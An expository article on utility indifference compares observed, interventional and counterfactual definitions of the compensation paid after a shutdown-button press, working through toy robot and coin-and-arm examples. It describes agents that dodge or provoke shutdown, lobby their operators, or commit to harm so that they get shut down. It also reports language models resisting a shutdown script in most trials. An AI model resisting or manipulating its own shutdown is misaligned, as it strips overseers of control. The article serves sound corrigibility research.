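# Interventional and counterfactual definitions of the compensation in utility indifference

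## The shutdown button, the compensation and three levels of causal question

Utility indifference is a method from AI safety research for removing an artificial agent's incentive to interfere with its own shutdown. The designers add a compensation to the agent's utility whenever someone presses its shutdown button, and they set the amount so that the agent expects the same utility with and without the press. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed the idea for an AI wired to explosives that a human guard is ready to detonate. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned it into a small formal model of a shutdown button. The compensation depends on the utility the agent would have received without the press, which nobody observes once the button is pressed. That quantity has several possible definitions, at different levels of causal reasoning.

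### Why a button creates incentives

For an agent that maximises its normal utility, U_N, the score its programmers attached to ordinary work, keeping the button unpressed helps with almost anything U_N might reward, because a shutdown ends the work. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument is not enough to predict how real systems will behave. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, and the argument doesn't show how the agent weighs them. The objection applies less to the formal model, where the programmers write down the whole utility function and only expected values count.

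Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and told them, partway through, that the next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Some of the resistance was therefore probably confusion about the instructions, so the study is weak evidence about what a competent maximiser of U_N would do.

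The obvious remedy is for the programmers to write a second function, the shutdown utility U_S, which takes over after a press and rewards shutting down properly. But a large enough reward gives the agent a reason to cause the press. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad restates, covers both failures. It shows that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational preference, an agent that can influence the button will prevent a press if it prefers what follows without one, and cause a press if it prefers what follows with one.

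### The three-step model

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent first takes an action, a1. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone. The agent observes which they did and takes a second action, a2. The first action may change the probability of a press, so the agent could use it to manipulate the programmers' choice.

Suppose a delivery robot gets a normal utility of 10 if it continues and a utility of 2 if it shuts down, and the operator presses the button half the time. If the robot just works, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it dodges the operator, its normal utility falls to 9 and the chance of a press falls to 0.1, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. The robot therefore dodges. If it also receives a compensation of 20 after a press, working normally gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 22 = 16. Provoking the operator also lowers its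 normal utility to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 0.9, which gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 22 = 20.7, so the robot now provokes the operator.

At intermediate levels of compensation, neither dodging nor provoking the button press beats normal work. Let r be the total value of the pressed branch, including the compensation. Dodging beats normal work when 8.1 + 0.1r exceeds 5 + 0.5r, that is, when r is below 7.75. Provoking beats it when 0.9 + 0.9r exceeds 5 + 0.5r, that is, when r is above 10.25. The safe window runs from 7.75 to 10.25 only because manipulation loses the agent a full unit. If the loss is some smaller amount c, the limits become 10 − 2.25c and 10 + 0.25c, which both approach 10 as c shrinks. Compensation of 8, added to the 2 for shutting down, makes r exactly 10 and removes the incentive to manipulate however small the loss is.

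A constant payment of 8 works only while the prospects stay put. If the robot comes into a windfall that makes continuing worth 100, it again has every reason to guard the button. Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment depend on the first action. The agent's overall utility U is

U = U_N(a1, o, a2) if the observation o shows no press,

U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if it shows a press,

with the compensation

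f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

Here E is the expected value for an agent that has taken action a1, given the condition after the bar. The first term is a bonus for the normal utility the agent forgoes, and the second is a penalty for the shutdown utility it expects to collect anyway. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8.

If the button is pressed, the agent expects E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1), and substituting f reduces this to E[U_N | no press; a1]. If the button is not pressed, the agent expects the same amount by definition. The probability of a press therefore drops out, and the agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; a1] alone. Dodging and provoking are now worth 9 each, and normal work is worth 10. Since f does not depend on the second action, a2, an agent that has seen the press chooses the a2 that maximises U_S, which is to shut down. With more than two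 actions, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every history, meaning the full record up to the button event.

Because of the penalty term, the robot won't give up even a little normal utility to keep its shutdown equipment working. If it lets the equipment decay, so that U_S after a press falls from 2 to −50, the compensation rises from 8 to 60 and the total stays at 10. Soares and colleagues proved this and considered it the harder defect to repair. The bonus term has a different defect, which leads into causal reasoning. E[U_N | no press; a1] is an average over the cases in which the button stays unpressed, so an agent can raise it by arranging for a press in the bad cases, for instance with a mechanical arm that presses the button after an unlucky coin toss.

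### Structural causal models

"What the agent would have earned without the press" can mean at least three things, which a structural causal model distinguishes. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa et al., 2020) defines such a model by four components: the variables of interest, background variables determined outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a function for each variable of interest that computes its value from its causes. These functions, the causal mechanisms, are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the background variables, or exogenous noise. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber et al., 2018) applies these models to learning agents. It calls the noise "scenarios" and describes it as everything about the environment that the agent cannot influence.

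The delivery robot needs two variables. B records whether the operator presses the button, and Y is the robot's score before any compensation, which is U_N without a press and U_S with one. There are two noise terms. The roads are clear or blocked with equal probability, and K is a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything else that moves the operator. The mechanism for B produces a press if K is below 0.2 on clear roads, or below 0.8 on blocked ones. The mechanism for Y reads the score off this table:

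| Roads | Score without a press | Score with a press | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Blocked | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |

Averaged over the roads, continuing is still worth 10 and shutting down is still worth 2, and the operator still presses the button half the time. But the operator now has a reason for pressing it, and that reason also affects the score.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

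The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a hierarchy, often pictured as a ladder with three rungs. Questions on the first rung concern what one learns by observing, such as what score to expect given that nobody pressed the button. Clear roads make up 80% of the unpressed cases, so the expected score is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13. This kind of average appears in f.

Rung two concerns interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation alone. Pearl writes do(B = 0) for setting the button to "not pressed". The operator's judgement then no longer affects the button, so the roads are as likely to be clear as blocked, and the expected score is 10. Observation and intervention can even favour opposite choices. In a medical example from Bareinboim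 and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40% if no one were. The doctors in the example mostly prescribe it to patients whose symptom is associated with a natural resistance to the disease, and those patients tend to survive anyway.

On rung three the question is about a case that has already happened. The operator pressed the button and the robot scored 1. What would this same trip have earned without the press? The calculation has three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists as abduction, action and prediction:

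1. Infer the noise from the observations. A score of 1 after a press occurs only on blocked roads.
2. Change the button. Replace the mechanism for B with B = 0.
3. Recompute the score with the inferred noise. Blocked roads and no press give 5.

If the robot had scored 3, we would have inferred that the roads were clear, and the answer would have been 15. Abduction does not have to determine the noise completely. Someone who knows about the press but has not seen the score can infer only that the roads were blocked with probability 0.8, so the expected answer is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7. We have to learn from the observations before changing the button, because they come from the world in which the press occurred.

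This last kind of question demands far more knowledge than the other two. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of models that no experiment can tell apart. In the first, a hidden coin decides whether a patient recovers or dies, and the treatment makes no difference. In the second, the side of the coin that means recovery with the treatment means death without it, and vice versa. Half the patients recover in either model, treated or untreated, so a randomised trial finds no effect. But the models disagree about whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it. In the first the patient would still have died, and in the second the patient would have lived. The trial data do not reveal which mechanism is right, so if a compensation depends on rung-three answers, somebody has to choose the mechanism.

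### Shared noise and attitudes to risk

In a simulation the programmer knows the mechanisms and can run both branches, either drawing the roads afresh for each branch or drawing them once and using the same roads in both. The second method is called noise coupling, or common random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe it as sharing the same exogenous noise across scenarios, so that their outcomes form pairs. For the robot, with the button set by hand, coupling produces the pair 15 and 3 or the pair 5 and 1, each half the time. Separate draws also produce the mixed pairs, 15 with 1 and 5 with 3. Coupling changes only which outcomes go together, so the unpressed branch by itself scores 15 or 5 with equal probability under either method.

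Coupling and abduction are easy to confuse because both produce two outcomes for the same noise. Coupling draws the noise afresh and needs no observation, so an agent can use it while planning, before anyone has touched the button. Abduction infers the noise from a case that has already occurred.

Whether the pairing matters to an agent depends on how it treats risk. An expected-utility maximiser ranks actions by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Such an agent is risk-neutral about total utility, including payments, so it values a certain 10 the same as an even chance of 15 or 5. *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility* compares it to a gambler who values every dollar equally. The agent can still be cautious about money or parcels, because its designers can build that caution into the utility function. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that someone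 who is risk-averse about a quantity may be risk-neutral about its logarithm. The agent of Soares and colleagues is risk-neutral about total utility, since it chooses its first action to maximise the expectation of U, which includes the compensation.

Soares and colleagues suspected that the defect in the bonus term came from conditioning on the unpressed button. They suggested that "counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might fix it, but left the investigation to future work. Their phrase could describe either a rung-two intervention or a rung-three counterfactual. Carey and Everitt describe a follow-up from 2016, causal indifference, that evaluates utility under an intervention on the shutdown instruction, a rung-two quantity. If the button is pressed when the roads are blocked, the intervention gives a bonus of 10, the average over all roads, while the counterfactual for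 that trip gives 5. Must the bonus be calculated for the same trajectory with the same noise, or is an average under an intervention enough?

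## Five definitions of what the agent would have earned without the press

There are at least five ways to define the bonus, including an intervention and a same-trip counterfactual. All five average the robot's normal utility without a press, but over different sets of trips.

Y₀ is the score that a given draw of the noise produces with the button set to "not pressed", and Y₁ is the score that the same draw produces with a press. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, call such a quantity a potential response. Every trip has both scores, but its record shows only one, Y. B = 1 means a press, h is the history, and τ is everything recorded after the button event, including the final score. The formulas omit the robot's first action because it is the same throughout.

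1. The observed average, E[Y | B = 0], is the mean over trips on which nobody pressed the button. It is the bonus term in the compensation of Soares and colleagues.
2. The interventional average, E[Y | do(B = 0)], which equals E[Y₀], is the mean over all trips if nobody can press.
3. The average per history, E[Y | do(B = 0), h], is the same mean, restricted to trips that share a history.
4. The average for the pressed cases, E[Y₀ | B = 1], is what the trips with a press would have earned without it.
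5. The per-trajectory payment, E[Y₀ | B = 1, h, τ], also takes account of everything that happened after the press.

Suppose the history includes a traffic forecast that the robot receives before it leaves, and the forecast is right nine times out of ten. The operator still looks at the actual roads.

| Definition | Bonus for the robot | Rung | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Observed average | 13 | One | Records of trips without a press |
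| (2) Interventional average | 10 | Two | Trips with the button disconnected |
| (3) Average per history | 14 if the forecast is clear, 6 if it is blocked | Two | The same trips, sorted by forecast |
| (4) Average for the pressed cases | 7 | Three by its notation, two by the data it needs | Trips with the button disconnected and the operator's decision on record |
| (5) Per-trajectory payment | 15 after a score of 3, 5 after a score of 1 | Three | The causal mechanism and the distribution of the noise |

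The average per history stays on rung two because the history comes before the button event, so disconnecting the button cannot alter it. We can run trips with the button disconnected, keep those with a clear forecast, and average their scores, which gives 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14. The same reasoning does not apply to the final score, because the button affects it. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, points out that selecting cases by what happened in the actual world generally gives a different answer from selecting them by what happens after the intervention. For the robot, the second kind of selection is impossible because no trip with a disconnected button ends with a score of 1.

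### One hypothetical world or two

The average for the pressed cases looks like a counterfactual, since its formula combines a press that happened with the score that would have followed without it. Park and Lee list expressions of this form under rung three. Statisticians call this quantity the untreated mean among the treated, and they need it whenever the people who receive a treatment differ from everyone else. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives the example of a policy maker who wants to know what the graduates of a job-training programme would have earned without it. The earnings of the general population are a poor guide, because people who enrol have special needs and qualifications.

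Shpitser and Pearl describe the quantity as involving two worlds, but they also prove a theorem that reduces it to a single world. They add a variable W to the model that has the same causes as the treatment decision and no effects of its own, so it records what the decision would naturally be. The average for the treated is then an ordinary average under an intervention, among the cases with the relevant value of W. For the robot, this means letting the operator press the button as usual and recording each press, but cutting the wire between the button and the robot. The trips with a recorded press then score 7 on average. Cutting the wire does not affect the operator's decision, because the decision comes first.

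There are two ways to get the same number without cutting the wire on exactly those trips. If the records include the roads, a corollary by Shpitser and Pearl justifies the sum that gave 7 before, in which each road condition counts in proportion to its share of the pressed trips. If the records don't include the roads, the first two definitions and the frequency of presses are enough. The overall mean of Y₀ is a weighted average of its means in the two groups:

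E[Y₀] = P(B = 0) × E[Y₀ | B = 0] + P(B = 1) × E[Y₀ | B = 1].

On trips without a press, Y₀ is the observed score, so E[Y₀ | B = 0] is the observed average, 13. The left side is the interventional average, 10. So 10 = 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × E[Y₀ | B = 1], which gives E[Y₀ | B = 1] = 7. This calculation works because the button has only two positions.

Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, conclude that the rung of such an average is a matter of convention. Pearl's notation puts it on the third rung, but they put it on the second because it depends only on marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each outcome separately. A joint distribution also gives the frequency of each combination of outcomes. We can calculate that the pressed trips would have averaged 7 without the press even if we don't know which unpressed score belongs with which pressed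 score.

The per-trajectory payment does depend on the joint distribution of both branches, because it uses the value of Y₀ on a trip whose Y₁ we have seen. Cutting the wire no longer helps, because no single trip yields both scores: the robot never scores 3 or 1 with the wire cut, and a pressed trip never scores 15 or 5 with the wire intact. We could calculate a payment of 15 after a score of 3 only because we knew from the mechanism that both scores belong to clear roads. Park and Lee study experiments in which different mechanisms receive different versions of one input, much as the recorder receives a press here and the robot does not. They caution that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined and still be inaccessible to any experiment.

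The average per history and the per-trajectory payment differ only because of noise that the history does not determine. If the robot had seen the roads before the button event, both definitions would give 15 on clear roads and 5 on blocked ones, since nothing else in the example is random.

### Armstrong's groups of worlds

The oldest definition of the compensation works history by history. Armstrong considers an event X with two outcomes, X = 1 and X = 0, which here stand for a press and no press. Two possible worlds belong to the same group E if they have the same history up to X. Within the group, E1 contains the worlds with X = 1 and E0 those with X = 0, and U(E1) and U(E0) are their expected utilities. Every world in E1 then receives the same correction,

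U(E0) − U(E1),

which raises or lowers the average of E1 to the average of E0. The worlds in E0 keep their original utility.

Suppose the roads are clear and on record, but nobody learns whether the customer is at home until after the button event. Without a press, the robot scores 20 or 10 with equal probability, and with a press it scores 4 or 2. Armstrong's formula adds the difference between the two averages, 15 − 3 = 12, to both pressed worlds, which are then worth 16 and 14, with an average of 15. The result doesn't depend on whether the world worth 4 corresponds to the one worth 20 or the one worth 10, whereas a per-trajectory correction would have to pair each pressed world with an unpressed one.

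Soares and colleagues use the same formula for the compensation, with a history that contains only the agent's first action. The formula averages over anything that happens between that action and the button event, such as the state of the roads.

Armstrong's U(E0) is still an observed average, but within a single history. It equals the interventional average for that history if nothing outside the history affects both the event and the utility. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly to keep its probability constant. Another reason is that U(E0) is undefined if the agent works out in advance that X = 0 is impossible, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happens with the mechanical arm that presses the button after every unlucky coin toss. Once the history includes the toss, the button is pressed in every world where the toss was unlucky. An intervention still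 gives an answer, since it sets the button regardless of the arm.

An agent often cannot distinguish all the histories. Armstrong proves a lemma that lets it merge several groups of histories, use one correction for them all, and refine that correction later without making the earlier calculation wrong. The proof assumes that X is independent of everything before it. If a fair coin decides whether the robot's button is pressed, the corrections for clear and blocked roads are 15 − 3 = 12 and 5 − 1 = 4, which average 8, and the merged group also gives 10 − 2 = 8. If the operator decides instead, the unpressed trips average 13 and the pressed ones 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the merged correction is 11.6. The separate corrections average only 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 over the pressed trips. How finely the histories are divided therefore matters when the press depends on what came before it.

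### Environments that no agent can tell apart

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) gives a minimal example of how the per-trajectory payment depends on facts that experiments cannot supply. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that acts in turns and may see only part of its environment's state. In this example, the agent acts once and has two actions, each of which leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability.

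In one environment, chance determines the outcome after the agent acts, separately for each action. In another, a hidden starting state determines beforehand which outcome each action would have. The state is one of two, which are equally likely and look the same to the agent. Whichever action the agent takes, one state leads to that action's first outcome and the other leads to its second.

Armstrong calls two environments equivalent if, under every policy, every continuation of every history has the same probability in both. These two are equivalent because, in both, the agent sees each outcome half the time after either action, and then the process ends. An agent could repeat the experiment forever without learning which environment it was in.

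Counterfactual equivalence is stricter than equivalence. It uses what Armstrong calls an environment policy, a complete list, fixed in advance, of how every random step would turn out for every action. Several agents share an environment if they all face the same list. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent if any such set of agents has the same joint probability of seeing any given set of histories in both. The first environment has four possible lists, each with probability 1/4, because the outcomes of the two actions vary independently. The second has two, each with probability 1/2. Suppose one agent takes the first action and another takes the second. The probability that the one gets the first outcome of its action and the other gets the second outcome of its action is 1/4 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Counterfactual equivalence implies equivalence, but this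 pair shows that the reverse is false.

In the button example, the first action is leaving the button alone, with outcomes 15 and 5, and the second is pressing it, with outcomes 3 and 1. A fair coin decides between each action's two outcomes. The first four definitions all give a bonus of 10 in both environments. After a press and a score of 3, the per-trajectory payment is 10 in the first environment, where the score carries no information about what leaving the button alone would have earned, and 15 in the second.

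Let q be the probability that a trip scoring 3 with a press would have scored 15 without one. The payment after a 3 is 15q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 10q. Since each outcome must keep its frequency of one half, the payment after a 1 is 15 − 10q. Every q from 0 to 1 is consistent with the results of all possible experiments, so any payment between 5 and 15 is possible. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the joint distribution of scores with and without a press. Wu and Wang list several, including rank preservation, which sets q to 1 by assuming that the trips that score better with a press would also score better without one.

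The example is typical. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that, except for special models, two causal models can agree on all rung-two questions and disagree on rung-three questions.

Armstrong also proves that, for any finite number of turns, every environment has a counterfactually equivalent one in which all the randomness is in the initial state. The construction draws a complete list at the start, with the probability the original environment would give it, and stores it in the state together with a turn counter. The environment then reads the next entry each turn. The result has the form of a structural causal model. The construction can produce far more states than necessary. Applied mechanically to the two-action example, it produces about 488 million states, when eight would be enough.

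The theorem guarantees that a deterministic version exists, and all versions counterfactually equivalent to the original give the same per-trajectory payment, which depends only on the joint distribution of the two branches. The theorem doesn't help choose between the two environments above, because their deterministic versions give different payments. Armstrong's lists draw every random transition independently, so a programmer who writes a simulator with ordinary random steps after the button event has chosen a joint distribution, perhaps without noticing, in which luck after a press is independent of the luck the agent would have had without one.

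### A button that stays available

So far the operator has had one chance to press. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates a car factory whose button people can press at any of 25 time steps. The agent running the factory earns 2 for a petrol car before the press and −2 after it, and 1 for an electric car at any time. Without lobbying, people press after the sixth step, but the agent can divert some production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. At one level of lobbying power, Holtman found that the agent stopped lobbying when an electric car earned exactly 2 after the press. It lobbied for a later press when the car earned 1.5, and for an earlier one when it earned 2.5.

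The designers would have to know that figure before starting the agent, and if people chose it at the moment of the press, the agent could lobby them about the figure instead. Holtman credits Armstrong with the way out, which is to have the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when the press comes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, write the payment for a change from reward R to reward R′ as

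C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h),

where h is the history at the moment of the change and π is the agent's own policy. V* is the expected reward under the best policy for R, and V is what the agent expects to collect under R′. Both terms are averages over everything that might follow h.

When there are many possible press times, each partial history at which a press can occur has its own correction. Suppose the operator can stop the delivery robot either before it leaves, when only the forecast is on record, or halfway, when the robot has seen the roads. After a clear forecast, the bonus for an early press is 14. The bonus for a late press is 15 if the roads are clear and 5 if they are blocked.

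"Without the press" can mean without this press or without any press at all, but the two readings give the same result here. At the halfway point, the compensation makes the pressed branch worth 15 or 5, the same as the unpressed one. At the start, the robot therefore expects 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14 whether or not a late press is possible. This argument requires the later history to contain every fact that influences both the press and the score, as it does once the robot has seen the roads.

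The observed average and the average for the pressed cases extend in the same way, by also conditioning on the partial history and the time of the press. The per-trajectory compensation needs a separate value for each complete trajectory after each possible press, and a joint distribution that links the unpressed branch to every pressed one. A factory with 25 possible press times would have 25 of these pairings, and no one can confirm any of them from the factory's records.

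## When the reasons for pressing also affect the utility

The definitions disagree when presses happen mostly in good cases or mostly in bad ones, and an agent can often influence which cases end in a press. Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. Normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or first build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The arm has no effect on the coin, so a good compensation would not reward the agent for building it.

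### The coin and the arm

All the definitions keep the original penalty. On average, it cancels the shutdown utility and leaves the agent with the bonus when the button is pressed. If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands heads, the button stays unpressed and the agent gets 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets the bonus. Each outcome happens half the time, so building the arm is worth 5 plus half the bonus.

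Soares and colleagues calculated the values for the observed average. The values in the other rows of this table come from the same calculation applied to the other definitions, assuming that without the arm nobody's decision to press depends on the coin.

| Definition of the bonus | Bonus when the arm presses | Value of watching | Value of building the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 10 | 5 | 10 |
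| Interventional average | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Average per history, coin not on record | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Average per history, coin on record | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average for the pressed cases | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The observed average is 10 because, once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent then receives as much for tails as for heads.

Under an intervention that keeps the button unpressed, the coin still lands tails half the time, so the bonus is 5. That is the correct average over all tosses, but the agent receives it only on tails, when continuing would have earned nothing. On heads it still collects the full 10. Replacing the conditional average with a plain do() therefore removes only half of the perverse gain. (An agent that planned entirely on E[U_N | do(no press)], instead of receiving it as a bonus, would value the arm at 5.)

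The average for the pressed cases is 0 because the coin landed tails in all of them. The average per history depends on what the history contains. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent learns the result of the toss and the state of the button from a single observation, so the history before the button event contains only the decision to build the arm. The bonus is then 5, as with the plain intervention. If the designers instead record the result of the toss in the history before the press, the bonus after tails falls to 0.

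Soares and colleagues compare the agent's reasoning under the observed average to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Their agent acts as if it were sure that the button will stay unpressed, so a commitment to press on tails seems to prevent tails. Under the interventional average, the agent no longer reasons this way. The 2.5 that remains arises because the agent receives an average bonus for cases that are worse than average.

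A toy arm does no harm, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't press its own button could commit itself to destructive actions after every disappointment, so that the programmers press it.

### The size of the incentive

How much the agent gains depends on a single statistic. Let N₀ be the normal utility that a case would yield without a press, which for the delivery robot is the score Y₀. B is 1 if there is a press and 0 if there is none, p is the probability of a press, and b is the bonus. For any first action, the agent expects

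V = E[(1 − B)N₀] + p × b.

The first term, E[N₀] − E[B × N₀], covers the unpressed cases, where the agent collects N₀ itself. The second term covers the pressed cases. The three bonuses give the following values.

- With the average for the pressed cases, b = E[N₀ | B = 1] = E[B × N₀] / p. Then p × b = E[B × N₀], which cancels the subtracted term, so V = E[N₀].
- With the interventional average, b = E[N₀]. Then V = E[N₀] − (E[B × N₀] − p × E[N₀]). The bracket is the covariance of B and N₀, so V = E[N₀] − Cov(B, N₀).
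- With the observed average, b = E[N₀ | B = 0], so both branches are worth the same and V = E[(1 − B)N₀] / (1 − p). The numerator equals (1 − p) × E[N₀] − Cov(B, N₀), so V = E[N₀] − Cov(B, N₀) / (1 − p).

The covariance is negative if presses tend to occur when normal utility is low, positive if they tend to occur when it is high, and zero if the press and the utility are unrelated. With the arm, E[B × N₀] is 0 because every pressed case is worth 0. Since p × E[N₀] is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, the covariance is −2.5. The three formulas then give 5, 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 and 5 + 2.5 / 0.5 = 10, as in the table.

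E[N₀] is the utility the agent would expect if the button were disconnected. When the compensation is the average for the pressed cases, a risk-neutral agent therefore ranks its first actions as if there were no button. It still cares about anything that changes N₀, but it gains nothing by moving presses from one case to another.

The gain under the interventional average is 1 − p times the gain under the observed average, so switching to a plain do() intervention removes a share p of the incentive. The share was one half for the arm only because the arm presses half the time.

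Suppose the agent can enter a lottery that yields 1,000 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, and an arm presses the button after every loss. The lottery yields 10 on average, but the agent values it at 1,000 if the compensation uses the observed average and at 19.9 if it uses the interventional average. Using do() therefore removes 99% of the distortion, though the agent still values the lottery at almost twice its average yield.

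Suppose a risky job yields 10 in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case an accident makes continuing worth −990. Continuing is then worth 0 on average. If an arm presses the button after the accident, the agent values the job at 10 under the observed average and at 9.9 under the interventional average. Under either definition, it would choose this job over a safe one worth 9. The intervention barely helps because presses are rare. A shutdown button that people use only in emergencies is likely to resemble this case more than the lottery.

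A positive covariance reverses the incentive. Suppose an existing arm presses the button on heads, so that the covariance is +2.5. Leaving the arm in place is then worth 0 under the observed average, 2.5 under the interventional average and 5 under the average for the pressed cases. Dismantling it is worth 5 under all three, so the observed and interventional averages give the agent a reason to remove a working link to its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues noticed this incentive for the observed average.

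The delivery robot doesn't need an arm, because the operator already presses more often on blocked roads. Its covariance is 3.5 − 0.5 × 10 = −1.5, so its expected total is 13 under the observed average, 11.5 under the interventional average and 10 under the average for the pressed cases. If the operator pressed half the time without looking at the roads, all three would be 10. The robot would therefore give up to 3 units of normal utility under the observed average, or up to 1.5 under the interventional average, to make sure the operator sees the roads.

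The penalty could go wrong in the same way if the designers replaced E[U_S | press] with an average under do(press), because it would no longer match the cases in which the agent incurs it. For the robot, the penalty would be 2, but pressed trips yield an average shutdown utility of 1.4, so the robot would lose 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 overall. The observed average is the right choice for the penalty because U_S applies in exactly the pressed cases.

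### Estimating the average for the pressed cases

The average for the pressed cases removes the incentive completely, and the designers can calculate it without knowing the causal mechanism. The subtraction that gave 7 for the robot works for any button with two positions:

E[N₀ | press] = (E[N₀] − P(no press) × E[N₀ | no press]) / P(press).

Trials with the button disabled supply E[N₀], and records of ordinary operation supply the rest. Nobody has to know why the operator pressed.

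*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) proves the corresponding result for medical treatments. Dawid and Senn think that doctors should not base decisions on what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, an approach they call "dangerously misguided". But they accept the average for the treated, because they can define it without a second version of any patient. Like the experiment with the cut wire, their definition separates the treatment the patient or doctor intended from the one the patient receives.

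Their theorem identifies the whole distribution of outcomes as well as the mean. In one of their examples, 21% of women recover in a trial that withholds the treatment. When women choose for themselves, 21% of all women go without the treatment and recover. Women who choose to go without it therefore account for the trial's entire 21%, so no woman who wants the treatment would have recovered without it.

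The theorem has two main conditions besides the two-position treatment. First, some cases, but not all, must receive the treatment in ordinary conditions. Second, if a patient would have chosen a treatment anyway, imposing it must not change the distribution of outcomes. For a button, the second condition means that a case the operator would have left alone must turn out the same whether the wire is connected or cut. An agent that can detect a cut wire might violate this condition by behaving differently during the trials.

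*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a casino to show how much a choice can reveal. Each gambler either stays at a slot machine or moves to the one beside it. Drunk gamblers prefer blinking machines and sober ones prefer quiet ones, and the casino sets the machines to pay least on the choice each gambler is inclined to make. When gamblers choose for themselves, they win 15% of the time, whether they stay or move. State inspectors, who assign gamblers to machines at random, measure a win rate of 30%, the legal minimum.

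Half the gamblers are inclined to stay and half to move. For those inclined to stay, the formula gives the chance of winning if they move as (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45, which matches the casino's payout table. The gamblers don't know that drink and blinking lights affect their choices, yet those choices still give information about which machine would pay. Similarly, an operator's press can be informative about N₀ even if the operator couldn't explain it.

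The formula works only if the trials and the ordinary records come from the same mix of cases, an assumption Dawid and Senn consider very doubtful in medicine. They cite TARGET, a trial that compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The two halves had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed from the start, and outcomes among patients taking lumiracoxib also differed between the halves.

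Such a mismatch sometimes produces an impossible probability. In ordinary operation, 40% of the robot's trips are both unpressed and score 15. If only 30% of the trips with a disabled button scored 15, the formula would imply that a pressed trip had a probability of (0.3 − 0.4) / 0.5 = −0.2 of scoring 15 without the press. Dawid and Senn treat such a result as evidence against the assumptions, once sampling error and bias are ruled out. An agent that calculates both averages from one model of the world avoids the mismatch, but the accuracy of its compensation then depends on the accuracy of the model.

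Rare presses also magnify errors in the bonus, because the formula divides by the probability of a press. If the operator presses once in a hundred cases, an error of 0.1 in E[N₀] becomes an error of 10 in the bonus. But the agent receives the bonus only when the operator presses, so its expected total is off by just 0.1.

The designers can avoid the subtraction by cutting the wire and recording each attempted press, as before. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call a more general form of this procedure counterfactual randomisation and work out which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample with it. Each case can go through a given mechanism only once, so even with the greatest possible experimental control, an experimenter cannot sample a distribution that requires the same variable under two different conditions. This rules out the per-trajectory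 payment but not the average for the pressed cases.

### What the history has to contain

A sufficiently detailed history also removes the incentive. Within a single history h, the observed average is E[N₀ | no press, h], the interventional average is E[N₀ | h], and the average for the pressed cases is E[N₀ | press, h]. These are equal if the press gives no further information about N₀ once the history is known. This requires the history to contain every confounder, meaning every fact that influences both the press and the normal utility. Shpitser and Pearl state the exact condition using the backdoor criterion, which tests on a causal diagram whether a set of recorded facts accounts for all the confounding.

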